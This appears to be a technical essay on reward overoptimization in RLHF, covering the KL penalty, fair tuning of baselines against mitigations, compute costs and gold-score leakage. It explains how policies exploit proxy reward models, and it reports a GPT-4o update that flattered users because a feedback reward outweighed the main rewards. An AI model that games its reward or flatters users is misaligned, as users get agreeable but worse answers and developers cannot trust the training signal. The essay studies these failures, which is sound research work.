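# Hyperparameter robustness as a benefit of reward-overoptimization mitigations

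## Background: reward models, the KL coefficient and the argument over tuning

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's responses, developers fit a second model to those comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score well on the second model. This second model, called the proxy reward model, is an imperfect stand-in for human preferences. Heavy training against it eventually produces responses that score well without being good. From then on, the proxy reward keeps rising while real quality falls, a stage researchers call overoptimization.

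The usual defence against reward overoptimization is a penalty on how far the language model moves from its starting point. The weight on that penalty, the KL coefficient, is a hyperparameter, meaning a number that developers choose before training. Researchers have also proposed many other mitigations, such as scoring each response with an ensemble of reward models. A mitigation can beat ordinary training at a poor coefficient and still reach no higher quality than ordinary training at a good one. Its benefit is then unclear, but it may be more robust, either because it needs less tuning or because bad tuning does less damage.

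Overoptimization also happens in deployed models. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert describes a GPT-4o update that agreed with nearly anything users told it. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and rolled it back three days later. Training had used a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that signal outweighed the main rewards. Offline benchmark results looked good. Expert testers had said the model felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery.

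### The training objective

The language model in training is the policy, π, and a frozen copy of its starting state is the reference policy, π_ref. For a prompt x and a response y, the proxy reward model returns a score r(x, y). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to choose the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected proxy reward. The second is the KL coefficient, β, times the KL distance, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference policy. This distance, in nats, is the average of ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. If training has made a response ten times as likely, the log-ratio is ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and with β = 0.05 the penalty lowers that response's reward by about 0.115. Implementations usually spread the penalty over the response's tokens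 and add the reward model's score at the final token.

This objective has an exact solution, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use as an idealized form of reinforcement learning. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

When β is large, the exponential factor is nearly the same for every response, so training hardly changes the policy. As β shrinks, the policy puts more probability on the responses the proxy scores highest, including those it scores highly by mistake. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but increased how often the model's responses won comparisons.

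### Proxy and gold models

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of responses at many points in training, and collecting that many human ratings costs too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, and treated its scores as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then trained policies against a proxy alone, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored the results with both models.

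In another version of the set-up, described by Lambert, Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, then optimized against one model and scored with the other. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. All of these designs measure the gap between two models, but not the further gap between the labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their own work.

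### The gold-score curve

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL distance. For reinforcement learning they found that it follows

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the proxy. (The paper writes them as α and β; a and b leave β free for the coefficient.) The gain rises, peaks and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the place of the peak:

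R′(d) = a − b ln d − b = 0, so ln d* = a/b − 1 and d* = exp(a/b − 1)

The second derivative is −b/d, which is negative, so this is a maximum. Putting ln d* back into the formula gives the height:

R(d*) = d*(a − b(a/b − 1)) = b·d*

A policy is overoptimized when d is greater than d*. The curve returns to zero at exp(a/b), which is e times d*. Because KL distance is the square of d, the KL distance at that point is about 7.4 times the KL distance at the peak. Beyond it, the policy is worse than the one training started from.

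The exponential makes the peak's position very sensitive to the proxy. Gao and colleagues could fit every size of reward model with the same a, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, numbers chosen only for illustration, the peak is at d* = e² ≈ 7.4, a KL distance of about 55 nats, and its height is about 1.5. For a better reward model with b = 0.15, the peak is at d* = e³ ≈ 20, a KL distance of about 400 nats, and its height is about 3. Stopping at the first proxy's peak while optimizing the second would give up about a quarter of the gain available from the second.

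More preference data also increases the safe KL distance, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of the problem, that the achievable gain grows like the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL distance allowed and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The distance worth allowing therefore grows only with that logarithm. Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit the predicted dependence on data well. They tested best-of-n sampling (draw n responses and keep the one the proxy scores highest) and a reweighting of sampled responses, but left policy training to future work.

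The formula of Gao and colleagues has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for the very start of training. The alternatives they tried with a finite slope extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. The formula also describes only one optimization method. Best-of-n follows a different curve, d(a − b d), with its own constants, and uses far less KL distance for the same gain. They therefore advise against using KL distance to compare how hard two different methods have optimized. Comparing a mitigation with the baseline at equal KL distance can mislead in the same way, and comparing their peaks avoids the problem.

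### The penalty as a stopping rule

Gao and colleagues set β to zero in nearly all their runs. They varied it in one group of runs, where the policy and the proxy reward model had 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that the gold score depended only on the KL distance the policy had reached. A policy trained with a higher β settled at some distance, and a policy trained with β at zero had the same gold score when it passed that distance. They describe the penalty's effect on the gold score as "akin to early stopping". The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance but not the gold score.

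Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, which contradicts the finding of Gao and colleagues. Lambert makes the claim in passing, so the measurement deserves more weight, but it comes from one set of prompts and mostly default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues warn that this result in particular could be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also penalizes large steps away from a recent version of the policy, and they could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty.

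If the finding holds, the tuned baseline is hard to beat. This baseline is ordinary training against one reward model, with the KL coefficient β, learning rate and stopping point chosen by search. β affects where a run ends on the curve but not the curve itself, so choosing β amounts to choosing where to stop. A good enough search ends near d*, with a gold score near b·d*. A mitigation that only limits how far the policy moves follows the same curve and has the same peak. It will still look much better than a baseline run to e times d*, where the whole gain is gone.

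*InfoRM* (2024) shows how large this effect can be. It proposes a reward model based on information theory and reports its baseline at five KL coefficients and three learning rates. In one comparison judged by GPT-4, InfoRM won 62.0% and lost 11.2% against a baseline with β = 0.1, but won 49.0% and lost 19.5% against the same baseline with β = 0.001. InfoRM still led, but changing the baseline's KL coefficient reduced its margin of wins over losses by about two-fifths.

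A mitigation can also produce a curve that no choice of β can. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge". It limits how far the policy can follow a faulty proxy but does not repair the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable. In a sweep over β, this method reached a higher gold score than any penalized run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a method that avoided overoptimization at KL distances where penalized runs had already failed.

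Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested periodically resetting the reference policy to the current policy on a summarization task with a gold model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no β they tried matched that without resets. For the largest of their newer Qwen models, at 1.5 billion parameters, the plain KL penalty scored 82.5% and the resets 82.0%. A tuned baseline can therefore match the resets in some cases but not others, and finding out which requires a search over the baseline's settings.

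### The dispute over peak scores

The argument about robustness starts when a tuned baseline matches a mitigation's peak score, the best gold score a method reaches over all the settings tried. On one view, the mitigation has then shown no gain. It adds machinery, often several more reward models to train and run, to reach a score that tuning one number could have reached. *ODIN* (2024) includes a section on how much reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward, tuning alone can remove. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) found in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* that proper tuning often changed the ranking of the algorithms they compared, so a win over an untuned rival is weak evidence. Lambert also observes that many regularization methods appear in the literature and vanish in the next generation of models,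 while the KL penalty remains in most RLHF systems.

The opposing view is that a peak score doesn't show how hard it is to find settings that reach it, since the score is the same whether half the settings tried came close or only one did. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) make this case for reinforcement learning in general in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. In over 4.3 million runs, mostly on simulated robots, they found that several popular modifications of PPO raised its tuned performance but also made it depend more on tuning for each task, which a table of peak scores would not have shown.

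A bad hyperparameter setting can erase the benefit of training. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, studied direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model but has a parameter, β, that plays a similar role to the KL coefficient. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations of β and learning rate differed by about 295 Elo points, calculated from pairwise wins. The whole gain over the starting checkpoint was 176 points, and the worst combinations ended below that checkpoint.

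Both sides can accept the same data. They part over whether the search for β is cheap enough to ignore. Adkins and colleagues concede that someone who wants the top score on one benchmark, and for whom tuning is no burden, may have no reason to care about sensitivity. A developer who trains a large model once is in a different position, all the more so because finding the peak takes a gold score and a real deployment may have none. (An experiment that picks β with a gold score of that kind suffers from gold-signal leakage.)

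### Two claims of robustness

"More robust to hyperparameters" can mean that a method needs fewer training runs to reach a good setting. To test this, a developer can give the mitigation and the baseline the same tuning budget (the number of runs or amount of compute allowed for choosing settings) and compare the results of the two searches. The budget has to cover every setting that must be chosen, including any that the mitigation adds.

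Hyperparameter robustness can also mean that a method loses less when the KL coefficient β is set badly. The relevant quantity is regret, the gold score lost by using a given β instead of the best one. To measure it, one fixes β at a value that is too small or too large, without tuning it, and records the drop.

Published work easily conflates the two meanings. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares PPO training with two reward models. Overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank with the 13-billion-parameter model, but held up much better with the 70-billion-parameter one. This is evidence of lower regret at small coefficients with the larger model. The paper also suggests that larger reward models may be "easier to tune", but that is a claim about the number of runs, which the sweep did not measure.

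A method can have either property without the other. Suppose a method works only in a narrow band of β, but the band is the same for every model and dataset. A published default then works on the first run, even though values outside the band perform much worse. Another method may have small regret in β because its performance barely changes with β, but add an ensemble size and an uncertainty weight that each need their own search. Tuning it can then take more runs than tuning the plain baseline.

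## Tuning the baseline and what the tuning costs

A tie between the plain KL penalty and a mitigation is only as informative as the hyperparameter search behind the baseline's score. The steps below are for finding the baseline's peak score and checking it before comparing it with the mitigation's. Much of the evidence on such searches comes from direct preference optimization (DPO) and simulated control tasks, where a run usually takes far less compute than reinforcement learning against a reward model.

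### Choosing the ranges

A value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. In the exact solution to the training objective, the reward appears only as r/β, so a reward model whose scores are twice as spread out needs twice the β to produce the same policy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues therefore rescaled the reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting policy's responses. After this rescaling, a β taken from another project that did the same is at least in the same units.

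Sometimes the reward's scale can't be known in advance. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), researchers train a student model on a reward derived from the changes that reinforcement learning made to a teacher model. The scale of that reward depends on the KL coefficient used to train the teacher, which nobody can recover from the finished checkpoints. They conclude that no single coefficient will suit every pair of models.

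The best β depends on the reward model, even in the same units. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the β that gave better results was smaller for the 70-billion-parameter reward model than for the 13-billion-parameter one. A mitigation that changes the reward, such as an ensemble, therefore needs its own search over β. If the mitigation and the baseline share a β that suits only one of them, the comparison is unfair to the other.

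Published values still help to set a first range. The final models of *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training project, used β = 0.05 at 8 billion parameters and 0.07 at 70 billion. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports 0.1 for its final reinforcement learning run. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), researchers chose 0.02 and 0.03 after what they call a minimal search, because the gold score improved somewhat at those values. Because β acts through a ratio, the grid should rise by a roughly constant factor. The values 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 cover all of these choices with some room on either side.

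Learning rates also need careful tuning. The OLMo 2 developers found that their models needed much higher learning rates than an existing Llama 3.1 recipe used.

### Searching the settings together

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), researchers tuned one setting at a time. They held β at 0.2 while they compared learning rates, then kept the best learning rate fixed while they compared values of β. This takes little compute, and it works when the best learning rate is the same at every β.

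Tuning the learning rate and β one at a time can miss the best combination if the best learning rate depends on β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at β = 0.1 a high learning rate scores 52 and a low one scores 50. Tuning the learning rate first would fix it at the high value, which then scores only 45 at β = 0.01, so the best result found is 52. The untested combination of the low rate and β = 0.01 might have scored 58, because a policy that changes slowly can work with a weaker penalty. Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching β and the learning rate jointly for this reason, which takes twelve runs for four values of β and three learning rates.

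Tuning the stopping point requires no extra training runs, because the researcher can score the checkpoints saved during each run and keep the best. The selection rule has to be the same for both methods. If the mitigation is evaluated at its best checkpoint and the baseline at its last, an overoptimized baseline will look worse than it would at its own best checkpoint.

### Winners at the edge of the range

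If the best setting is the largest or smallest value tried, a better one may lie outside the range, and the next step is to extend the range. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best β on their main dataset, by average benchmark score, was 0.01 for every size of Qwen3 model. Because 0.01 was the lowest value in their grid, they describe it as a preference within the grid, not an optimum.

With a small grid, it is hard to avoid a winning value at the edge of the range. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) tested seventeen algorithms on 2-billion-parameter models. Each algorithm had 27 settings, which combined three learning rates, three KL coefficients β (0.05, 0.1 and 0.3) and three values of an algorithm-specific hyperparameter. The paper's table of winners covers fifteen algorithms in three set-ups, and in 31 of those 45 cases the winning β is 0.05 or 0.3,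 an edge of the range. Chance alone would give about 30, since two of the three values are edges, so the grid can hardly locate a peak in β.

The learning rates are more informative. In 30 of the 45 cases the winner is 10⁻⁷, the lowest value tried, and none is 10⁻⁵, the highest. Many of these algorithms might have done better at a still lower rate. (Some winners have a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is missing from the grid as the paper describes it, so the real grid was probably a little finer.)

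With more runs, the search ranges can be checked statistically. Omi and colleagues calculated the share of trials with at least one hyperparameter within 5% of the end of its range, both for the top tenth of trials and for all trials. If good settings clustered near the ends of their ranges, this share would be clearly higher among the top trials. The median difference was 0.1 percentage points, which suggests that the ranges were wide enough.

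### Fresh seeds before claiming a match

The top score in a hyperparameter search is usually due partly to luck. If nine settings were equally good and their scores differed only through random variation with standard deviation σ, the best of the nine would score about 1.5σ above their common average. The remedy, for both the baseline and the mitigation, is to rerun the best setting with new random seeds and report only the new scores.

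Early in a search, compute is better used on new hyperparameter settings than on extra seeds. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so it makes sense to leave repeat runs until the end of the search.

A new seed must also change the training run for the repeat to measure random variation. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that runs with different seeds produced identical models because the seed was never passed to the component that orders the training data. Anyone who trusted those repeats would have concluded that the method had no random variation.

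Even after the reruns, failing to find a difference between two methods' peaks is not evidence that they match. In Li's experiments on grade-school mathematics problems, ordinary DPO had a standard deviation of 2.27 percentage points over five seeds. For two methods with that spread and five seeds each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±3.3 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about forty seeds per method. A researcher claiming that peaks match should choose a margin beforehand, say two points, and check that the whole interval lies inside it.

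### Equal settings, equal budgets and exhaustive search

One way to compare methods on equal terms is to tune none of them. Li ran ordinary DPO and 19 variants of it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using five seeds and the published default hyperparameters for each method. After correction for multiple comparisons, no variant was significantly better than ordinary DPO, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li explains that practitioners often use defaults and that a sweep for every variant would have multiplied the number of runs.

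This is good evidence about what people get when they use the defaults, but much weaker evidence about peak scores. Two variants scored about four points above DPO and still missed the corrected significance threshold, so the experiment could easily miss a gain of that size. SimPO's result also depends on its settings. Li used β = 0.1, which is below the entire range that *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched for SimPO, 0.3 to 3.0. At 7 billion parameters, with β unchanged, SimPO went from last place to first among the five methods tested. Li doubts that tuning would overturn the general conclusion, but an experiment with fixed settings cannot test that.

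With equal budgets, each method gets the same number of runs and keeps its own best setting. Spangher and colleagues did this, and chose the values to search after talking to the methods' developers. The tuning was needed because only four of the fifteen algorithms in their table had the same best KL coefficient in all three set-ups. For DPO, the best coefficient was 0.05 when a simple rule scored the summaries and 0.3 when a learned reward model did. For PPO, it rose from 0.05 to 0.1. These shifts are less certain than they look because the grid was coarse and neighbouring settings may have scored about the same.

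Researchers can also easily fail to give both methods equal tuning budgets. For one of its models, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* lists three values of β for DPO. For its own modified DPO, it lists three values of β and five of a new parameter, which makes fifteen combinations if the researchers tried every pair. Even if the new parameter had no effect, the best of fifteen noisy scores would be about 0.9 standard deviations higher, on average, than the best of three.

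An exhaustive search continues until more runs stop changing the answer. Omi and colleagues came closest to this. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, running about 200 trials for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. The tasks were robotics, navigation and Atari games, not language. In the continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. This is expected when the leading algorithms have similar peak scores, because a search can come within a point of each peak and still rank them in the wrong order. In the Atari games, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 trials while the best scores kept rising.

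For overoptimization, a search large enough to produce a usable model may therefore be too small to support a claim that two peaks match. The range of 25 to 50 trials doesn't apply directly, though, because one of the algorithms in that study had twelve hyperparameters to tune, and the plain KL baseline has two or three that matter most.

### Whether good settings carry over

A single search would be enough if the best β were the same everywhere. Mahadik and colleagues tested whether it is for DPO on Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tried the same nine core settings at every size, combining three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) with three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), and added others for a total of 10 to 18 per size. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo apart, which means that the best model would win about 84.5% of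 comparisons with the worst.

They measured transfer with a normalized regret,

(best score − score of the transferred setting) / (best score − worst score)

which is 0 if the transferred setting is the best of the nine on the new model and 1 if it is the worst. Moving the winner from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters cost nothing. Moving it from 1.7 to 4 billion gave a regret of 0.997. Distance in size did not predict the loss, since the much longer jump from 0.6 to 8 billion gave only 0.287. Direction mattered as well: 4 to 14 billion gave 0.784, and 14 to 4 billion gave 0.251.

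Changing the preference data could be just as bad. The researchers ran the same nine settings on UltraFeedback, a second preference dataset, and then used the best setting from each dataset on the other.

| Model size (parameters) | Main dataset to UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback to main dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4 billion | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
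| 14 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the two largest sizes, the best setting for one dataset was the worst of the nine for the other. However, normalized regret doesn't show how large the loss was, and when performance varies little across the grid, the worst setting is nearly as good as the best. Each setting was trained with only one seed, so chance may have produced some of the reversals.

Developers do reuse settings in this way. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), researchers swept DPO's hyperparameters on one dataset, then enlarged the dataset and kept the old settings, reasoning that the training procedure had not changed. With the same seed, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 72.7%. The new data may have caused the drop, or the old settings may no longer have suited the larger dataset, and only another sweep could distinguish the two.

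Pooling results from many past searches works better than copying the single best configuration. For each algorithm, Omi and colleagues took the best tenth of trials from many control tasks and used the median value of each hyperparameter as a new default. On held-out tasks, the average score rose from 0.47 with the software library's defaults to 0.70 with the pooled defaults, compared with 0.93 with full tuning. The pooled defaults gave about half the benefit of tuning without any search on the new task. Nobody has a comparable collection of runs for β in RLHF, but the result suggests that a field-wide default could provide some of the benefit of tuning, though not all of it.

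### Cheaper searches

The most obvious way to save compute is to stop weak candidates early. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of settings after about 30% of training with the final ranking. The rank correlations were 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. At 4 billion parameters, the leader at 30% was also the final winner, so a short search on the target model beat the setting copied from the 1.7-billion model by as much as any candidate could. Stopping candidates before 30% is risky. On UltraFeedback, the correlation for chat benchmarks at 1.7 billion parameters was only 0.08 after about 20% of training, compared with 0.72 at 30%.

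Overoptimization makes partial runs more treacherous than these figures suggest, because the settings that do best early can be the ones that later collapse. Take the gold-score curve R(d) = d(a − b ln d) again, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, and two runs with invented distances:

| | d at 30% of training | Gold score | d at the end | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small β | 5 | 1.39 | 15 | 0.88 |
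| Large β | 3 | 1.14 | 7 | 1.48 |

A researcher who picks the run that leads at 30% of training and trains it to the end scores 0.88 instead of 1.48. Saving checkpoints solves this, because the run with the small β peaks at d ≈ 7.4 before reaching 15, and the checkpoint saved at the peak also scores about 1.48.

Checkpoints can replace most of the search over β. If β only determines where a run stops on the curve, as Gao and colleagues found, one long run with a small β passes through every distance at which runs with larger β would have settled. Scoring its checkpoints then amounts to sweeping β, and only the learning rate needs separate runs. Confirming the chosen point with a run at a matching β is still prudent. The learning-rate schedule also complicates this, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long schedule has not had the final low-rate steps of a shorter run.

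A search algorithm can also use the results so far to choose the next setting. Mahadik and colleagues simulated several such algorithms on surfaces fitted to their data. Given time for eight full runs on each of two parallel workers, most of the algorithms usually beat random search, and one (conformalized quantile regression) beat it on all four surfaces tested. With a budget of about two full runs, none beat random search, because the budget ran out before they had learned anything. For a dozen candidates and two hyperparameters, a plain grid search works about as well.

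### Controllers that adjust the coefficient

Some developers let β vary during training so that the policy reaches a chosen KL distance. Ziegler and colleagues introduced this for language models because runs with the same β and different seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances, which made them hard to compare. After each measurement their controller computes the relative error and changes β in proportion:

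e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

The clip function limits the error to 20% in either direction. If the target is 8 nats and the policy is at 10, the raw error is 0.25, the clipped error is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. If the policy is at 7, the error is −0.125 and β falls by 1.25%. Since β can rise by at most 2% per update, raising it tenfold takes at least 117 updates. The runs on stylistic tasks had about 2,000 batches, so with one update per batch there would have been time to correct even a bad initial β.

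Later versions differ in speed and complexity. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) multiplies β by 1.5 when the KL distance is more than 20% above target, divides it by 1.5 when the distance is more than 20% below, and keeps it between 0.02 and 0.15. Five updates can move β across that range. If the right β is 0.01, the lower limit prevents the controller from ever reaching the target. *Pixelis* (2026) adds terms for the accumulated error and the latest change in error. This controller settles faster but has three gains to set, and its developers advise retuning them for models of other sizes.

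A controller removes the dependence on the reward's scale and much of the variation between seeds. Someone still has to search for a target KL distance, because the best target changes with the reward model. When comparing methods, the target is therefore a hyperparameter that replaces β. Targets borrowed from other papers can also be in different units. The target of 8 nats in one of Ziegler's experiments applied to a whole continuation of 24 tokens, or about 0.33 per token, while the 0.15 in *Pixelis* is per token.

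Controllers have since become less common. In *Lecture 10* of his course, Lambert notes that TRL, a widely used training library, deleted its controller in a rewrite, and that current practice is to use a small fixed β or none at all. The GLM-5 and Kimi K3 teams dropped the penalty altogether. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Many of these recipes rely on rewards that a program can verify, which are much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so they are only weak evidence that β no longer matters when the reward is learned.

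### What large projects disclose

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, including about nine days of post-training. The team ran each post-training stage several times to sweep learning rates and other hyperparameters. The DPO sweep took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job, and reinforcement learning took about five days. Nine reinforcement learning runs of that length, one after another, would take 45 days, compared with 56 for the whole project.

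For the earlier 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the developers tried five learning rates for supervised fine-tuning and five for DPO. Neither of the best rates was at the edge of its range. The developers ran the best fine-tuning rate with one additional seed. This is sensible engineering, but it is much less tuning than the twelve joint settings and repeated seeds that a claim about matching peak performance would need.

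The price of a run explains much of this. *Tulu 3* reports that PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took 4 hours on one, which makes a PPO run 14 times as expensive. Its developers left PPO untuned, found that it scored slightly below DPO and acknowledged that more tuning could well have raised its score. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), one reinforcement learning run on eight H100s took about two days for a 4-billion-parameter model and five days for an 8-billion-parameter one. Nine runs of the larger model would use 8,640 GPU-hours, or about $17,000 at the $2 per hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. That would be a noticeable expense for an academic group, though perhaps not for a company training one small model.

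### A worked cost comparison

Suppose a full baseline run uses 100 units of compute. Training nine settings to the end uses 900. Running all nine to 30% and continuing only the best one uses 9 × 30 + 70 = 340. Now suppose a mitigation works at its default settings, adds 30% to the compute for a run, and requires 40 units of extra reward-model training. One run then uses 130 + 40 = 170 units, half as much as the shortened baseline search.

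These numbers are illustrative, and modest changes reverse the order:

| Assumption changed | Baseline | Mitigation | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340 | 170 | Mitigation |
| Partial runs mislead, so all nine must finish | 900 | 170 | Mitigation |
| The mitigation also needs nine settings, with the same early stopping | 340 | 482 | Baseline |
| Three baseline settings are enough | 160 | 170 | Baseline |
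| A published β works the first time | 100 | 170 | Baseline |
| Each method needs six further full runs | 940 | 950 | Baseline, barely |

How much tuning the mitigation needs has the largest effect. Trying n settings with the same early stopping takes 39n + 131 units, which passes 340 at the sixth setting. If one of those settings is the number of reward models in an ensemble, the 40 units grow too. The overhead per run matters less, because with a single mitigation run it would have to reach 200% before the two totals were equal.

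The six runs in the last row of the table can be read as repeats with new seeds, needed to show that the peaks match, or as later models trained with the same settings. In both cases the baseline needs its search only once, while the mitigation adds overhead to every run. If each later model also needs new reward models for the mitigation, the order reverses after three further runs instead of six. But the transfer results of Mahadik and colleagues weaken the second reading, since a β chosen for one model and dataset may be a bad choice for the next.

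The better choice can depend on whether a developer compares elapsed time or compute. A developer with enough hardware can train all nine partial runs at once and finish the best one in the time of a single full run, 100 units. The mitigation takes at least 130 units, and up to 170 if its reward models have to be ready before training starts. A team short of time rather than GPUs would therefore finish sooner by tuning the baseline.

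None of these totals includes scoring the candidates. In the study by Mahadik and colleagues, which used language models as judges and scored many intermediate checkpoints, evaluation took 3,395 of the 11,849 H100 GPU-hours (29%). Human raters would cost more, and they would have to score nine candidates for the baseline search but only one for the untuned mitigation.

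## Choosing the coefficient with the gold score

Scoring nine candidates is a problem even when ratings cost nothing. Researchers usually choose the run with the best gold score as the tuned baseline, which requires knowing the gold score of every candidate. But overoptimization matters only because developers can't consult the gold score freely. An experiment showing that a well-chosen β matches a mitigation can therefore depend on information that a real developer would lack.

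### How the gold score leaks into tuning

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that developers use a reward model because people cannot rate every response a policy produces in training. In experiments like those of Gao and colleagues, a gold model removes that limit, so researchers can score the policies trained at every β. They then use the gold score both to choose the tuned baseline and to evaluate it.

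A developer with only the proxy could not choose β this way. In the exact solution to the training objective, lowering β never lowers the expected proxy reward. The smallest β in the grid therefore gets the highest proxy reward, and it is also the most likely to overoptimize.

Gold-signal leakage takes three forms, and the remedy for one can leave the others in place:

| How the researcher chooses β | What goes wrong | Remedy |
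|---|---|---|
| By the same gold scores that the paper reports | The reported score is too high | New prompts and new seeds for the report |
| By the same gold model, on held-out prompts | The choice favours policies that exploit this model's errors, and the report has the same errors | Another gold model or human raters for the report |
| By a signal that deployment would lack | The score may be correct, but a developer could not have found that β | Tuning only with signals that deployment would have |

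If an experiment defines the gold model's score as the truth, the gold model has no errors to exploit. Using held-out prompts then leaves only the question of whether a developer would have such a score.

### How much better the winner looks than it is

As before, the winner's score is about 1.49σ too high on average if the nine settings are equally good and their scores have independent noise of standard deviation σ. For a win rate near 50% on 500 prompts, σ is √(0.25/500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the winner looks about 3.3 points better than it is. The bias is somewhat smaller if all nine settings are scored on the same prompts, because noise that raises every score equally doesn't affect which one wins.

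Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a general limit on this bias:

bias ≤ σ√(2I)

Here I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the measured scores, and it expresses how strongly the choice depends on the noise. Selection bias is largest when the settings are equally good, so that the choice of β doesn't matter. With nine such settings, each is equally likely to win, so I = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and the limit on the bias is 2.10σ, compared with the exact value of 1.49σ. If one setting is far ahead of the rest, it wins whatever the noise, and both I and the bias are close to zero.

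Selecting among checkpoints as well as runs increases the bias. Scoring twenty checkpoints from each of nine runs requires no extra training, but it produces 180 candidates and raises the upper limit on the bias to 3.22σ. The actual bias would be well below that, since neighbouring checkpoints have similar scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes the same bias on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by users' votes. A few favoured companies could test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best. The paper simulates this with up to 50 private variants and concludes that it systematically inflates ratings. With 50 equally good variants and independent noise, the winner's score would be about 2.25σ too high.

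Fresh data removes the bias because the choice is then independent of the new scores, so I is zero. New prompts are enough for a claim about one finished model, since a model that is better because of a lucky training run is still better. A claim about a setting or a method also needs new training seeds, because that luck won't carry over to the next run.

Defenders of the tuned baseline can reply that picking one of nine settings takes very little information from the gold score, at most 2.2 nats (about 3.2 bits). This is largely right as an argument about overfitting to the gold model, but a few bits can still make a large difference to the result. On the gold-score curve with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, a run that stops at d = 7.4 gains about 1.48, while a run that continues to d = 20 gains almost nothing. Choosing the better run takes only one bit of information, but that choice determines almost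 the whole benefit of training.

### Cheaper signals

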